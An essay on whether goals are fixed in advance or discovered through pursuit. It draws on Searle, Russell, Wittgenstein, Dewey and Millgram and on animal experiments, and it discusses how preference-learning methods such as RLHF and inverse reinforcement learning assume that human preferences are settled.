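# Whether goals are fixed in advance or discovered through pursuit, and what follows for learning human values

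## What it would mean for a goal to be fixed in advance

People often reach a goal, find that it does not satisfy them, and revise it. Sometimes they say afterwards that they never really wanted the first thing. Philosophers, psychologists and economists disagree about what happens when people do this. Some think that the person had a definite goal from the start and needed experience to find out what it was. Others think that nothing settled the goal until the person had pursued it for a while. The dispute belongs to the theory of desire and of rational choice. It now also matters in practice because engineers build AI systems that infer what people want from what they choose and say, and most of their methods assume that the person's goal is already settled.

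### What it takes to satisfy a desire

Much of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher John Searle, whose book *Intentionality* (1983) deals with mental states that are about something. The condition of satisfaction of such a state is what must be true for it to succeed. In *Intentionality and its Place in Nature*, Searle (1990) gives the example of Robert, who believes that Ronald Reagan is President. His belief's condition of satisfaction is that Reagan is President. For a desire or a goal, the condition is whatever must be true for it to be fulfilled. If someone wants a glass of water, getting one fulfils the desire, no matter who brings it. Intentions are stricter, as Kissine (2007) explains in *Direction of Fit*. A man who intends to lift his arm has not carried out his intention if somebody else hoists the arm with a rope and pulley.

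When a belief doesn't match the world, the believer should change the belief, whereas someone with an unmet desire tries to change the world. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit, which is mind-to-world for beliefs and world-to-mind for desires. Searle illustrates it with Cinderella, who goes into a shop with her foot size as given and looks for a shoe, while the prince takes the shoe as given and looks for a foot. Kissine objects that calling the mind or the world "responsible" for a mismatch is only a metaphor. If one person wrongly predicts rain and another vainly wishes for it, the world fails to match either mind, and the metaphor doesn't explain why the two cases differ. Philosophers have not agreed on a literal account to replace it.

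Even the rough contrast makes it seem odd that people who get what they asked for and are dissatisfied say they made a mistake. Searle remarked that one cannot put an unfulfilled desire right by calling it mistaken, yet these people speak of a mistake when the world fits the desire as they stated it. The natural place to look for the mistake is in a belief they held about their own desire, since beliefs can be false. But such a belief can be false only if there is some fact about the desire that it contradicts, and the dispute is about whether there is always such a fact.

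A goal is an end that a person has adopted and acts on over time. On the theory that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes as the most widely held, a desire is a disposition to do whatever one believes will bring about some state of affairs. A preference ranks one thing above another. A value is a standard, such as privacy or fairness, that a person uses to judge outcomes and can offer as a reason for a preference. A reward function, a term from AI, gives each outcome or action a number for how good it is for the agent.

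### One tenant, three readings

A person tells a letting agent that she wants "somewhere quiet to live". The agent finds her a silent house in the country, and she rents it but is uneasy there. She moves again and ends up content in a flat on a busy street, with a bedroom at the back.

Her words to the agent expressed her stated goal, meaning the condition of satisfaction that she could represent or express at the time. The country house brought fulfilment, in the sense that the stated condition obtained, whether or not it pleased her. It did not bring contentment, which would have required that she come to know the place, accept it and stop looking. (Bertrand Russell went so far as to define what a person desires by what brings the seeking to an end.)

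Perhaps she wanted a flat like the last one all along and did not know it. If so, her goal was hidden from her, but facts about her already determined which homes would satisfy her. Her first request was an inaccurate report of what she wanted. We can properly call the change "discovery", because her months in the country taught her something that was already true when she walked into the agent's office.

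Or perhaps her goal was indeterminate when she made the request, because no fact yet settled whether a back bedroom on a busy street would count as "quiet". Living in two places then led her to make the goal precise, a process called specification. Her request was correct but incomplete. It ruled out a bedroom above a nightclub but didn't settle whether the flat she ended up in would qualify. The original goal also limits what can count as a more exact version of it. If she had ended up happily above the nightclub, it would be a stretch to say that she had worked out what she meant by "quiet".

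The remaining possibility is that living in these places gave her a new preference. The silence of the house might have made her like the sound of other people, and a year somewhere else might have made her like something different. This is construction, and psychologists have looked for it in experiments where the way a question is asked changes what people prefer. On this reading, her first request may have been true of her when she made it and has since gone out of date, so there was no error to correct.

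The readings differ on what would have happened if she had started with a houseboat or a suburban cul-de-sac. If she had a hidden goal, then with enough trying she should still arrive at much the same sort of flat. Under specification, she could end up in any of several homes, all recognisably quiet, while construction allows homes that her first request would never have covered. Nobody can rerun her life to check, and even if different routes led to the same sort of flat, that would not prove she had a hidden goal, since they might each have produced the same new liking.

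A single reading also need not fit everything about one person. The tenant may always have been easily woken by traffic and only later discovered it. What she meant by "quiet" may have been unsettled at first and later come to mean quiet at night. Her fondness for the street below may have developed after she moved in.

### What people leave unsaid

The idea that goals are discovered is appealing partly because people put so little of what they want into words. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on desire, Nora wants tea. She might want to have a cup or to drink one, soon or merely some day, and there is a fact about which of these would satisfy her. Even if she wants to drink a cup now, she could protest if the tea were stale, laced with arsenic, or brought by a robber. In *Getting What You Want*, Grant and Phillips-Brown (2019) conclude from such cases that a person can want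 something without having a desire that every way of getting it would satisfy. Their Millie wants to drink milk, but she has no desire that drinking spoiled milk would satisfy. *Desire satisfaction and its discontents* (Farokhi Kakesh 2023) defends the older view, that a desire for something to be so is satisfied exactly when it is so.

The older view implies that the country house did satisfy the desire the tenant stated, so her unease needs another explanation. On Grant and Phillips-Brown's view, she may never have had a desire that just any quiet place would satisfy. This does not establish that she discovered a goal she already had, because something can go unsaid without having been settled. Nora would refuse the arsenic as soon as anyone mentioned it, which is good evidence that her goal already excluded it. If the agent had asked the tenant about a busy street and a back bedroom, she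 might have said yes on Monday and no on Tuesday, which would suggest that her goal had not settled the question.

The University of Western Ontario's *The Basic Structure of Intentionality, Action & Meaning* summarises Searle's view that mental states have specific conditions of satisfaction only against a Background of shared abilities and dispositions. This seems to explain why nobody needs to mention arsenic. It helps less with back bedrooms, because people with much the same background disagree about them.

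### The standard assumption in choice theory

Economists usually assume that a rational person has a complete and transitive ordering of her options. Complete means that for any two options, she prefers one or is indifferent. Transitive means that if she ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, she ranks A at least as high as C. They also assume that her choices reveal this ordering. If an observer is to combine choices from different days, the ordering must also be stable over that time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* explains that when such an ordering covers a finite number of options, one can assign each option a number u such that the person prefers A to B exactly when u(A) is greater than u(B).

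The tenant's choices are hard to fit into this picture. Suppose the busy-street flat was on the agent's first list, and the country house was still to let when she last moved. Then she chose the house over the flat, and later the flat over the house. This violates the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference, a basic consistency condition on choices. Under the axiom, if she chooses one option when another is available, she cannot choose the second on another occasion when the first is available.

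Each reading explains the violation by giving up a different part of the assumption. If her goal was hidden, the ordering was complete and stable throughout, but her first choice didn't reveal it because she was wrong about what life in the house would be like. Economists can handle this case by separating her beliefs about outcomes from her preferences over them, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences notes for complex choices such as a university course. If "quiet" was open, completeness fails because she had no ranking of the house against the flat when she first chose. If the preference was new, stability fails.

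The same entry distinguishes kinds of incompleteness, two of which closely match the first two readings. Some gaps in an ordering can be resolved in only one way, because the person already has a complete ordering that reflection or observation would reveal, as with a hidden goal. Others can be resolved in several ways, and what the person will end up preferring is still undetermined, as with an indeterminate goal. Still others cannot be resolved by anyone. The entry's example is someone unable to say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be better or worse than the extinction of the giant panda. Incompleteness is common and often harmless, since a person who knows which of five options she likes best doesn't need to rank the other four. It matters when somebody else has to choose for her among the options she hasn't ranked.

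An observer can sometimes detect a gap in someone's preferences. If the tenant cannot choose between the house and the flat, the agent could take a little off the flat's rent. If she was indifferent, the discount should make her choose the flat. If she still cannot choose, the two were incomparable for her. This test, which assumes that she values the discount, distinguishes a tie from a gap. But it cannot show whether the gap has one possible resolution or several, so it cannot distinguish a hidden goal from an indeterminate one.

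### How machines learn preferences

Preference learning means estimating what people prefer from their choices, ratings or corrections. The main difficulty is that people do not always choose what they like best, so researchers commonly use a model called Boltzmann rationality. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes and criticises this model. It makes the probability of a choice c proportional to exp(β × E[U(c)]), where E[U(c)] is the expected utility of the choice and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she approaches perfect optimisation. The model allows for mistakes but still assumes a settled ordering, represented by U. If she chooses the house over the flat once and the flat over the house once, and we have no information about her beliefs, the best-fitting estimate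 is that she likes them equally, which is wrong on all three readings.

Inverse reinforcement learning applies the idea to behaviour over time. The system observes a person, assumes she is roughly maximising a sum of rewards, and searches for a reward function that would explain what she did. With a single fixed reward function, it has to treat the tenant's months in the country as error, or as a step towards something else she wanted. It cannot represent a goal that changed while she lived there unless its designers add that possibility.

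Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on a reward estimated from human judgements of outputs. Typically, people compare outputs, developers fit a reward function to the comparisons, and the model learns to produce outputs that score well. The Boltzmann formula is also used here, with a stated comparison in place of an action. The method therefore assumes that people's judgements are noisy readings of a standard they already have, and that comparing outputs does not change that standard.

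Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that aligning a system with a person's rewards in this way assumes preferences that are "static, complete, acontextual, and asocial". They accept reward learning for narrow tasks in which people are willing to put their values on one scale. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) likewise finds that current methods of fine-tuning language models on human preferences treat those preferences as homogeneous and static. Assuming completeness causes a less visible problem. A reward function gives every outcome a number, so the fitted function ranks the house against the flat even if the tenant does not, and the numbers do not show whether the ranking came from her or from the fitting.

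This matters to anyone who tries to help her, whether a letting agent or a value learner (an AI system that infers what people value and acts on the estimate). If her goal is hidden, the helper can be wrong about it but can improve the estimate by asking how she sleeps or suggesting a month's trial, because each answer is evidence about a goal she already has. If her goal is indeterminate, the same questions will show what her request rules out, but she does not yet have a complete goal to estimate, so a helper who acts on one anyway has supplied part of it.

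## The difference between getting what you wanted and being satisfied

The tenant who asked for somewhere quiet got a silent house and was uneasy in it. Whether she got what she wanted depends on what determines what a desire is for. On the intuitive view, it is the person's own idea of the thing, so someone who wants an apple wants an apple, whatever eating it does for her. Bertrand Russell held in *The Analysis of Mind* (1921) that people want whatever will in fact end their restlessness, and that they can be quite wrong about what that is.

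### Russell's theory of desire

According to Russell, the common-sense view is that a desire is an attitude towards something imagined. On this view, a farmer who hopes for rain and a walker who expects it have the same thing in mind and differ only in their attitude to it. Russell thought that psychology counted against this. Najjar explains in *Russell's Criticisms of "the Common-Sense View of Desire"* that Russell cited psychoanalysts' patients, who acted for purposes they were unaware of, and the fact that people credit animals with desires without supposing that the animals foresee what they are after. Russell admitted that this evidence did not refute the common-sense view. Najjar adds that people can guess wrong about what they want even on the common-sense view.

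Russell's own theory starts with hungry animals. Hunger involves sensations with a property he called discomfort, and these sensations cause movements likely to stop the discomfort. The animal keeps moving until it finds food, eats, and is quiet for a while. Russell called the whole series a behaviour-cycle. In the definitions that Griffin (2015) quotes in *Russell's Neutral Monist Theory of Desire*, the purpose of a cycle is the result that ends it, and the animal desires that purpose for as long as the cycle lasts. Desire, for Russell, is therefore "a push, not a pull". It drives the animal away from its present condition, and the animal doesn't need to picture the condition it will end up in.

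After an animal eats, an observer may wrongly conclude that it had the meal in mind throughout. Russell thought that reflective people make the same mistake about themselves. If he was right, someone who finally gets a thing and feels that she had wanted it all along can't treat that feeling as evidence that she ever had it in mind. On his theory she did want it all along, because it was what would end her restlessness. Her goal was about as hidden as a goal can be, since none of her thoughts contained it.

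Russell defines a conscious desire as a desire together with a true belief about its purpose. People often have false beliefs instead, because only experience can show what will make a discomfort stop. He thought mistakes were unlikely with hunger, which everyone has had plenty of practice satisfying, and common with sexual desire among people who have little experience of it. Civilised life makes mistakes even more common, since people who restrain an impulse never learn what acting on it would have been like.

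Russell also saw that a false belief about what one wants can become partly true. Suppose a restless clerk wrongly decides that he wants to travel. He may then really come to want it, because believing that one lacks something one desires is uncomfortable. Russell called this a secondary desire and insisted that it was real. A journey would end the new discomfort but might not relieve his original restlessness. So although the theory is mainly about discovering what one wants, it also allows for constructing new wants, and the clerk would have trouble telling which had happened to him.

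### The punch in the stomach

Ludwig Wittgenstein, Russell's former student, thought the theory confused what ends a desire with what the desire is for. If a man wants to eat an apple and a punch in the stomach takes away his appetite, then by Russell's definition he wanted the punch, because it ended his search for an apple. Wittgenstein also pointed out, in a passage that Griffin quotes, that Russell's usage would make the remark "I wished for an apple but a pear has satisfied me" nonsense, although people say such things and others understand them.

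Both examples rest on the claim that a wish itself determines what would fulfil it. The belief that an apple will get rid of a certain hungry feeling is a hypothesis, which experience may overturn. But the wish for an apple is enough to establish that an apple would fulfil it, even if the man never gets one and never finds out how he would have felt.

Russell's definition made exceptions for cycles interrupted by death, an accident or a new cycle, so he could have called the punch an accident. He discussed an animal that falls off a cliff, struggles in the air and lies still at the bottom. Russell said nobody supposes it wanted to hit the ground, partly because the fall is so obviously mechanical and partly because an animal that survives one fall tends not to repeat it. Griffin finds neither sign sufficient. A stunned animal may get up and fall several times. And when a bottle slips from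 a man's hand, the hand and the bottle may move just as they would if he had meant to drop it. To call the event an accident, an observer must already know what the man was trying to do, which is what she was supposed to learn from the theory.

Another defence is that Russell defined a cycle partly by the result it tends to cause, and looking for apples does not tend to end in a punch. This defence is circular, because to work out how searches for apples tend to end, one must first identify them, and on this theory only their tendency identifies them as searches for apples. The defence also implies, as Griffin observes, that a police force that hardly ever catches a criminal desires that criminals escape.

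The philosopher Anthony Kenny, in *Action, Emotion and Will* (1963), focused on the exception for new cycles. If one cycle can interrupt another, then an observer who sees an activity stop cannot tell whether the animal has finished or has turned to something else. Kenny concluded that the definition was unusable, because one would have to identify the second cycle before the first, then a further one before the second, and so on without end. Griffin thinks the regress argument is too strong, because an observer needs to know only where the second cycle begins and not what it is for, but he agrees that the definition is unusable. His example is someone who goes to the fruit bowl for a banana, finds none left, and eats an apple. Until the very end, she behaves like someone who wanted an apple from the start.

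Griffin also imagines a man who sets out to do 75 push-ups but regularly gives in to exhaustion and settles for 50. According to Russell's theory, even with "tending" built in, his purpose all along was to do 50. This is a serious fault in a theory of how goals change. It treats whatever a person settles for as what she wanted from the beginning, so it can't describe someone giving up a goal she had. Russell's theory therefore cannot be evidence that people discover their goals, since it makes every revision a discovery by definition.

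Oddly, Russell had used much the same argument eight years earlier, against William James. James held, roughly, that a man's idea of his dog amounts to knowledge if it can lead him through a chain of experiences to the actual dog. Russell imagined setting out for the next street to look for his dog and falling on the way into a coal-cellar, where the dog had also fallen. He would have found the dog, but nobody would say that he had known where it was. James needed to distinguish intended results from accidental ones, and Russell doubted that he could do so without a theory of desire. Griffin uses the same story against Russell, but supposes that the dog is not in the cellar. The fall still ends the search, so on Russell's theory he must have wanted to fall into a coal-cellar. Griffin does not know why Russell missed this, but guesses that he trusted his exceptions to cover it.

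### Four ways a pursuit can end

Part of Russell's theory can survive the punch objection. Baumann, in *Ludwig's Punch and Bertie's Comeback*, points out that a desire can simply stop, as when someone gives up on having spaghetti today, and that this is different from relief. Russell could count a desire as satisfied only if its ending is pleasant and the person's own behaviour brings it about. That would rule out the punch, as well as a drug slipped into someone's coffee to make her happy. Shaw (2020), in *Desire and Satisfaction*, makes a related suggestion about appetites. In one sense, eating satisfies a desire to eat and a pill that erases the desire does not, because only eating ends it in the normal way, where "normal" refers to the biological function of appetite. A wish to live somewhere quiet has no obvious counterpart to that function.

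These repairs improve the account of relief, but what relieves a person can still differ from what she wanted. Baumann calls what she wanted the fulfilment condition and what relieves her the satisfaction condition. (Confusingly, Searle's "condition of satisfaction" is Baumann's fulfilment condition.) To be content and not just relieved, the person must also know what she has got and accept it. The table gives one example of each combination. The sandwich examples are Baumann's, with some details added, and the punch example is Wittgenstein's.

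| Outcome | Example | What she wanted, if relief decides | What she wanted, if her own idea decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fulfilled and content | Annie wants a ham sandwich, eats one and is full | The ham sandwich | The ham sandwich |
| Fulfilled but not content | She eats the ham sandwich, is still hungry, and stops looking for food only after some soup | The soup | The ham sandwich |
| Content but not fulfilled | The shop has only cheese sandwiches, and she enjoys one more than she would have enjoyed ham | The cheese sandwich | The ham sandwich |
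| Neither | On the way to the shop somebody punches her and she loses her appetite | The punch | The ham sandwich |

Russell's original theory gets only the first row right. Baumann's repair removes the absurd answer in the last row but doesn't supply a better one, and it doesn't fix the two middle rows. Russell might say that Annie acquired a secondary desire for ham by believing she wanted it, and that the sandwich ended this desire but not her hunger. That is a fair reply about the soup, but it doesn't help with the cheese, which ended her search without giving her any ham.

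Wittgenstein's view gives the right object of desire in every row, but it does not cover how things go for Annie afterwards. Anyone who used fulfilment to measure how well things turned out for her would count the second row as a complete success and the third as a failure. A letting agent makes this mistake if he closes the tenant's file because the house is silent.

Feelings are not a reliable measure either. Farokhi Kakesh describes a blindfolded man who enjoys something that tastes exactly like chocolate cake but isn't. He feels satisfied, but his desire for chocolate cake is unfulfilled, and he is not content in the sense used here because he does not know what he has eaten. Conversely, if a football fan's team wins and she doesn't hear about it, her desire is fulfilled but she feels nothing.

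Baumann accepts Wittgenstein's account of what a desire is for, and uses Russell to explain what people believe about their desires. There is something paradoxical about saying "I want to eat an apple but that won't satisfy me!", unless the speaker means that she would also like a steak or that the other fruit is worse. Baumann infers that a rational person who believes she wants something also believes getting it would satisfy her, at least to some degree. People learn from experience what satisfies them and form many of their desires accordingly.

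Two cases raise some doubt about this link. Baumann considers an addict who wants a drug but believes that, all things considered, taking it will not satisfy him. He counts the addict as irrational, partly for believing that he has such a desire. This seems harsh, since the addict's belief about his desire is true and he has excellent evidence for it. In the other case, from Grant and Phillips-Brown, someone works to make her name live on after her death, knowing that she will not be there to enjoy it and taking no pleasure in the attempt. She expects no feeling of satisfaction at any stage, yet she is not irrational. Baumann's link holds for her only if "satisfying" can mean just "worth choosing", which some of his wording allows.

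In ordinary cases, though, his proposal helps explain why people say they made a mistake when they get what they said they wanted and are disappointed. Annie did want the ham sandwich, but she was wrong to believe it would satisfy her. People often mispredict their own feelings in this way, and we don't need to assume a hidden goal to explain the error.

### Whether a request leaves out part of the desire

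People can be disappointed when they get what they said they wanted simply because their words left out part of what they wanted. Fara (2012), in *Specifying Desires*, gives the example of Fiona, who wants to catch a fish. Catching a poisoned minnow would satisfy none of her desires, because she wants a fish that is edible and big enough for a meal. Fara holds that the report "Fiona wants to catch a fish" is still true, though incomplete. Reports of desires would then differ from reports of beliefs, which on standard accounts are true only if they state precisely what the person believes. If Fara is right, catching the minnow fulfills Fiona's stated goal but not her desire, and she can throw it back without having changed her mind.

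David Braun replied in 2015 in defence of the standard account. Farokhi Kakesh sets out two of his arguments, using the example of Jamie, who wants a Persian rug for his living room and gets one made to hang on the wall. The first is that a speaker can say something false and still assert something true. On Braun's view, a teacher who tells her seminar "I want everyone to arrive on time" has literally said that she wants the whole human race to come, though she asserts this only about her students. Fiona may also be saying something literally false when she says she wants to catch a fish.

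Grant and Phillips-Brown test this idea by asking whether a speaker would take back her words when challenged. If someone objects that the teacher does not really want everyone to come, she will admit it. A woman who wants fresh milk and says that she wants milk has nothing to take back, since fresh milk is milk, just as a man who lives in the Marais has nothing to take back when he says that he lives in Paris. Fiona seems to be in the same position as the woman, so the argument from loose speech probably does not apply to her.

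Braun's other argument is that there are two desires. In Fiona's case, these would be a desire to catch a fish, which the minnow satisfies, and a desire to catch a fish fit for supper, which it does not. She remains unsatisfied because of the second. If Braun is right, she reported the first desire exactly, and the restriction to fish fit for supper belongs to the second.

People usually have some inclination to do what would satisfy their desires. Grant and Phillips-Brown imagine Trina, whose neighbour has put up a full-size plastic copy of Michelangelo's *David* in view of her kitchen. She wants a tree planted by the end of the day to hide it, but the only trees available are bonsais. If somebody offered to plant one at no cost or trouble to her, she would be indifferent. By contrast, a woman who longs for a Porsche but holds back because it would bankrupt her still feels inclined to buy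 it, and another desire outweighs that inclination. Trina has no inclination to accept the bonsai, even though she has no reason to refuse it. If she had a separate desire for any tree at all, she ought to be at least slightly inclined to accept.

Farokhi Kakesh objects that a person's inclinations matter only after we have settled what her words refer to. That may be right about the meaning of Trina's sentence, but someone who has to choose a tree for her needs to know what she desires, and her indifference to the bonsai is good evidence about that.

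### Restrictions that were there and restrictions that came later

Participants in this debate mostly assume that the restriction exists before the unwelcome fish or tree turns up, but it might form only at that moment. Farokhi Kakesh imagines somebody questioning Jamie about his rug. Jamie says a wall-hanging would be nice, but he really wants a rug that fits his living room. He also refuses a stolen rug and one that would give his family a fatal skin disease, and the questions could go on indefinitely. Farokhi Kakesh takes the answers to show that Jamie never wanted just any Persian rug. But Jamie had surely never thought about rugs that cause skin disease, and he would give the same answers if he made up each restriction on hearing the question.

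The answer depends on Jamie's attitudes before anyone asked. Trina wanted the tree to hide a statue, and a friend who knew this could have predicted her reaction to a bonsai before either of them had thought of one. The same is true of Fiona and the minnow if she was fishing for supper. In cases like these, the restriction was already part of the desire, because the purpose behind the desire ruled out the useless tree or fish. The stolen rug is less clear. Jamie may object to stolen goods in general, in which case he could want the rug and still refuse it, much as the other woman wants the Porsche.

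Purposes do not specify every detail. Suppose Jamie has his heart set on a rug he saw online, and his partner brings home one with a different pattern, which he is happy to keep. Farokhi Kakesh would say his first desire was frustrated and he formed a new one, which the rug satisfies. In a note she offers another explanation, that Jamie was wrong about how specific his desire was and any Persian rug would have satisfied it from the start. In the first explanation his desire changed, while in the second he discovered what it had been all along, and nothing he does that day shows which is right.

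Or Jamie may never have decided how much the pattern mattered. His behaviour before the rug arrived would be some evidence. If he had seen the same rug in a shop a week earlier, at a price he could easily afford, and had left it there because of the pattern, it would be hard to argue that any Persian rug would have done. If he would have bought it on some days and not on others, he probably hadn't decided about the pattern, just as the tenant may not have decided about the busy street. Grant and Phillips-Brown leave room for this because they do not try to say which ways of getting a thing a given desire rules out.

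### What disappointment is evidence of

The tenant's unease in the country is therefore weak evidence about her goal. It fits a hidden goal, an indeterminate goal and a new preference equally well. She may also have wanted exactly what she asked for, a silent house, and been wrong to think it would please her. In that case her request was accurate and complete, and there was no hidden goal behind it for a helper to find.

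Continued searching does not prove that anything in particular would end the search. Shaw mentions the possibility of an insatiable desire to eat, which persists even while the person is eating. Such a person has what he wanted and is still not satisfied, but it does not follow that he really wanted some other food.

Contentment is also weak evidence of what someone wanted beforehand. Annie enjoyed the cheese sandwich, but this does not show that she wanted cheese when she set out, since she may have started to like it only at the first bite. To find out whether she had a hidden goal, one would need to know what she would have accepted or refused before she reached the shop, and whether she already had her reasons for those choices.

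## How experience corrects a goal

One disappointment is weak evidence about what a person wanted, but people usually revise the goal and try again. A person states a goal, attempts to reach it, and judges the outcome by feeling or by reasoning. That judgment leads her to revise the goal, and the process repeats. She can learn something or go wrong at each step.

When the tenant asks for somewhere quiet, she is also predicting that she will like living there, and she may be wrong. By looking for such a place, she learns what it costs and whether she can have it at all, but she can't learn what living there is like unless she gets one. Even then, the cause of her reaction may be unclear. If the country house brought her silence together with a long drive to work and no neighbours, she could feel uneasy there without knowing why. To revise the goal well, she has to identify the cause and remember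 what she had expected. She may blame the silence when the drive was the problem, or settle for less and believe that she has learned what she wanted.

### Ends as working hypotheses

The philosopher John Dewey thought that goals begin as results that nobody aimed at. In *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922), he argued that people first threw things and shot without any purpose, noticed the results and liked some of them. They started throwing to get those results only afterwards, and they set up targets to make the activity more interesting. He called a foreseen result that guides a present choice an end-in-view. A sailor, for example, uses the thought of a harbour to direct his sailing, and when he reaches it he starts doing something else.

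An end-in-view begins as a wish. Something blocks what a person is doing, and she imagines a scene that would satisfy her. For Dewey, this scene is only a wish until she works out what would bring it about. People had long imagined flying, but flight became an aim only after they studied how a bird that is heavier than air stays up. The tenant's "somewhere quiet" is still close to a wish. She can act on it once she finds out, say, that traffic wakes her and which streets have little of it.

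In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), Dewey treated the judgement that something is worth having as a testable claim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy*, the claim is that if a person acted in a certain way, certain consequences would follow, and she would value them. She tests it by acting that way and seeing whether she does value them. Even if she does, the judgement remains provisional, because circumstances change and there are always alternatives she hasn't tried.

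A person can partly test a goal before acting on it. The encyclopedia describes someone who is walking to a lake and comes to a deep ditch. She finds a log that would bridge it, but the log is narrow at one end, her balance is poor, and there is a hungry-looking bear on the far side. Working out how to reach the lake changes her mind about going. Dewey concluded that it is irrational to treat an end as fixed before finding out what reaching it would require and what would follow. He also warned that attention to one desired consequence can hide the rest, as a finger held close to the eye hides a mountain. A tenant who checked only the noise level at each viewing would make this mistake.

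A failed attempt may even show the tenant that she had misdescribed her problem. When a treatment fails, a doctor may reconsider the diagnosis instead of trying another treatment for the same illness. The tenant might likewise conclude that her job had exhausted her and that noise had little to do with it.

Critics reply that every such test needs a standard, which must come from somewhere. The walker gives up the lake because she already fears injury, so perhaps she is only weighing things she valued before. Dewey conceded that any judgement relies on something the person values and does not question at the time, though she can question it on another occasion. But he denied that the weight of each value is fixed in advance. In the encyclopedia's example, a man who usually puts price and durability before style needs a suit for job interviews. He cannot tell from his old priorities how much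 style should count for this suit, and in working that out he comes to value style more.

Choosing a suit is not quite like testing a scientific hypothesis, because judging the suits changes what the man likes, while measuring the boiling point of water does not change it. If the stylish suit then pleases him, his pleasure confirms his judgement about what he likes, but that judgement helped to produce the liking. This would not have troubled Dewey, who did not believe in fixed ends. But it is another reason not to treat contentment with a revised goal as proof that the person had that goal all along.

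### Whether pleasure is evidence

Dewey relied on people's liking of results, which raises the question of why liking something should count as evidence. Elijah Millgram offered an answer in his paper *Pleasure in Practical Reasoning* (1993) and his book *Practical Induction* (1997). He argues against instrumentalists, who hold that all reasoning about what to do is finding means to ends that our desires have already set.

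The paper describes Michelle, who looked after plants in offices. When a tree lost almost all its leaves, she tried to save it because a replacement would be expensive. She pruned it, watered it and applied rooting hormone, and it recovered. She was thrilled, and decided that her next job would involve caring for living things. Pat, a dancer in New York, supported herself by waiting tables. She lost one job after another and cried all the time, but it took her a long while to see what was making her miserable. She finally quit a new job on the first day, before taking an order.

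Millgram compares pleasure with the conviction a person has when she opens the refrigerator and sees milk. She does not infer this conviction from other beliefs, and it can be wrong, but it is evidence that there is milk. He argues that pleasure is a judgement of the same kind, that something in one's present experience is desirable. It can also be wrong, as it is for a drug addict. A person can generalise from such judgements as she would from observations. Buckareff's review of Millgram's book, *Elijah Millgram, Practical Induction*, gives the example of a drinker who has found each pint of Guinness worth drinking and concludes that Guinness is worth drinking.

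An instrumentalist can explain these cases without any new kind of reasoning. The drinker already wanted a beer he would enjoy, and he predicts by ordinary induction from past pints that he will enjoy the next one. Michelle already wanted pleasure and found a new source of it. On this view, pleasure and displeasure indicate only how well things serve the desires a person already has, so she cannot learn from them what else to want.

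Millgram replies that Michelle wants to tend trees, which is different from wanting to get pleasure by tending them. If she cared only about the feeling, she would not care whether it was a reliable sign of anything. He compares this with someone who seeks out well-groomed, sincere-sounding young men with attaché cases just to acquire convictions. Once he notices what he is doing, they will stop convincing him. Pleasures similarly start to feel hollow when a person believes they are unconnected with anything worthwhile. Michelle, by contrast, can examine her own reasoning closely and still want to tend trees.

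He also argues that the background desire that instrumentalists assume becomes empty when they are pressed to say what it is. Suppose someone wants a blender, decides on a food processor instead, and finally buys expensive spices. When she chooses the food processor, the instrumentalist may say that she really wanted a glitzy kitchen appliance. When she buys the spices, he has to say that she wanted excitement in the kitchen, and after a few more changes of mind he will have to say that she wanted happiness. But she can't use a desire for happiness to choose what to buy until she has decided what would make her happy, and that is the decision he was supposed to explain.

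The book adds that people keep entering new areas of life where none of their desires match what they are learning. In an interview, *Practical Rationality and Division of Labor*, Millgram contrasts people with migrating birds. Winter comes at the same time every year, so a bird can do well with a built-in desire to fly south. But nothing could have equipped people in advance with the right goals for occupations that did not yet exist. Buckareff is not certain this answers the objection, since at least some of the conclusions Millgram calls practical look like plain predictions.

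Millgram also argues in the book that if desires needed no grounds, people could rationally desire whatever they liked at will, for instance by taking a pill. He thinks this is impossible in principle. Shemmer answers in *Instrumentalism and Desiring at Will* (2005) that a pill that fails to produce a real desire is just a bad pill, and that instrumentalists can accept desiring at will. Sydney Shoemaker had replied earlier that someone who could change her taste for broccoli at will could also change her desire to eat it. Shemmer notes that this reply concedes something to Millgram, because it makes the desire depend on the taste.

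The broccoli example raises a weaker objection, which Millgram's answers do not remove. Even if the tree satisfied no earlier desire of Michelle's, she may already have been disposed to enjoy that kind of work. Millgram accepts that different things are desirable for different people. If what is desirable for Michelle depends on dispositions like this one, she learned from her thrill something that was true of her before she saw the tree. She would then have discovered a taste and acquired a goal because of it. It would be odd to call the goal itself hidden, since nothing she had thought or done was aimed at it.

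### Hungry rats and unfamiliar food

Animal experiments give some evidence on whether a need alone can supply a goal. Bernard Balleine published the basic result in 1992, in *Instrumental Performance Following a Shift in Primary Motivation Depends on Incentive Learning*. He trained rats that were not hungry to press a lever for food. In separate sessions, away from the lever, some of the rats ate the same food while hungry, and the others did not. He then made rats hungry and let them press the lever, which no longer delivered food, so they could rely only on what they had already learned.

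Among rats that had trained while they were not hungry, hunger increased pressing only in those that had previously eaten the food while hungry. The others were just as hungry and had also learned that pressing produced food. Similarly, rats that had trained while hungry and were then well fed cut back their pressing only if they had previously eaten the food when they were not hungry. Balleine and Dickinson called this process incentive learning. The animal has to eat the food in the new state to learn how much it is worth in that state.

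If hunger alone had set the rats' goal, all the hungry rats would have pressed harder, yet the inexperienced ones did not. This gives Millgram some support, because the need did not become a desire for a particular thing until experience had connected the two. But the experiment also looks like a case of learning a fact. The food would have relieved the inexperienced rats' hunger just as well, and they could have learned this from one meal. People can often learn such facts by asking someone who has already had the experience.

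Consumption is not always necessary, even for rats. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (2013), Robinson and Berridge repeatedly paired a lever with a squirt of intensely salty water into rats' mouths, and the rats learned to shrink from the lever. The researchers then gave the rats drugs that made them crave salt, a state they had never been in before. When the lever next appeared, the rats approached and nibbled it before they had tasted salt in their new state. The attraction of a cue can therefore change at once with the body's needs. Working for a goal because of what one expects from it seems to depend more on experience.

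### Wanting without liking

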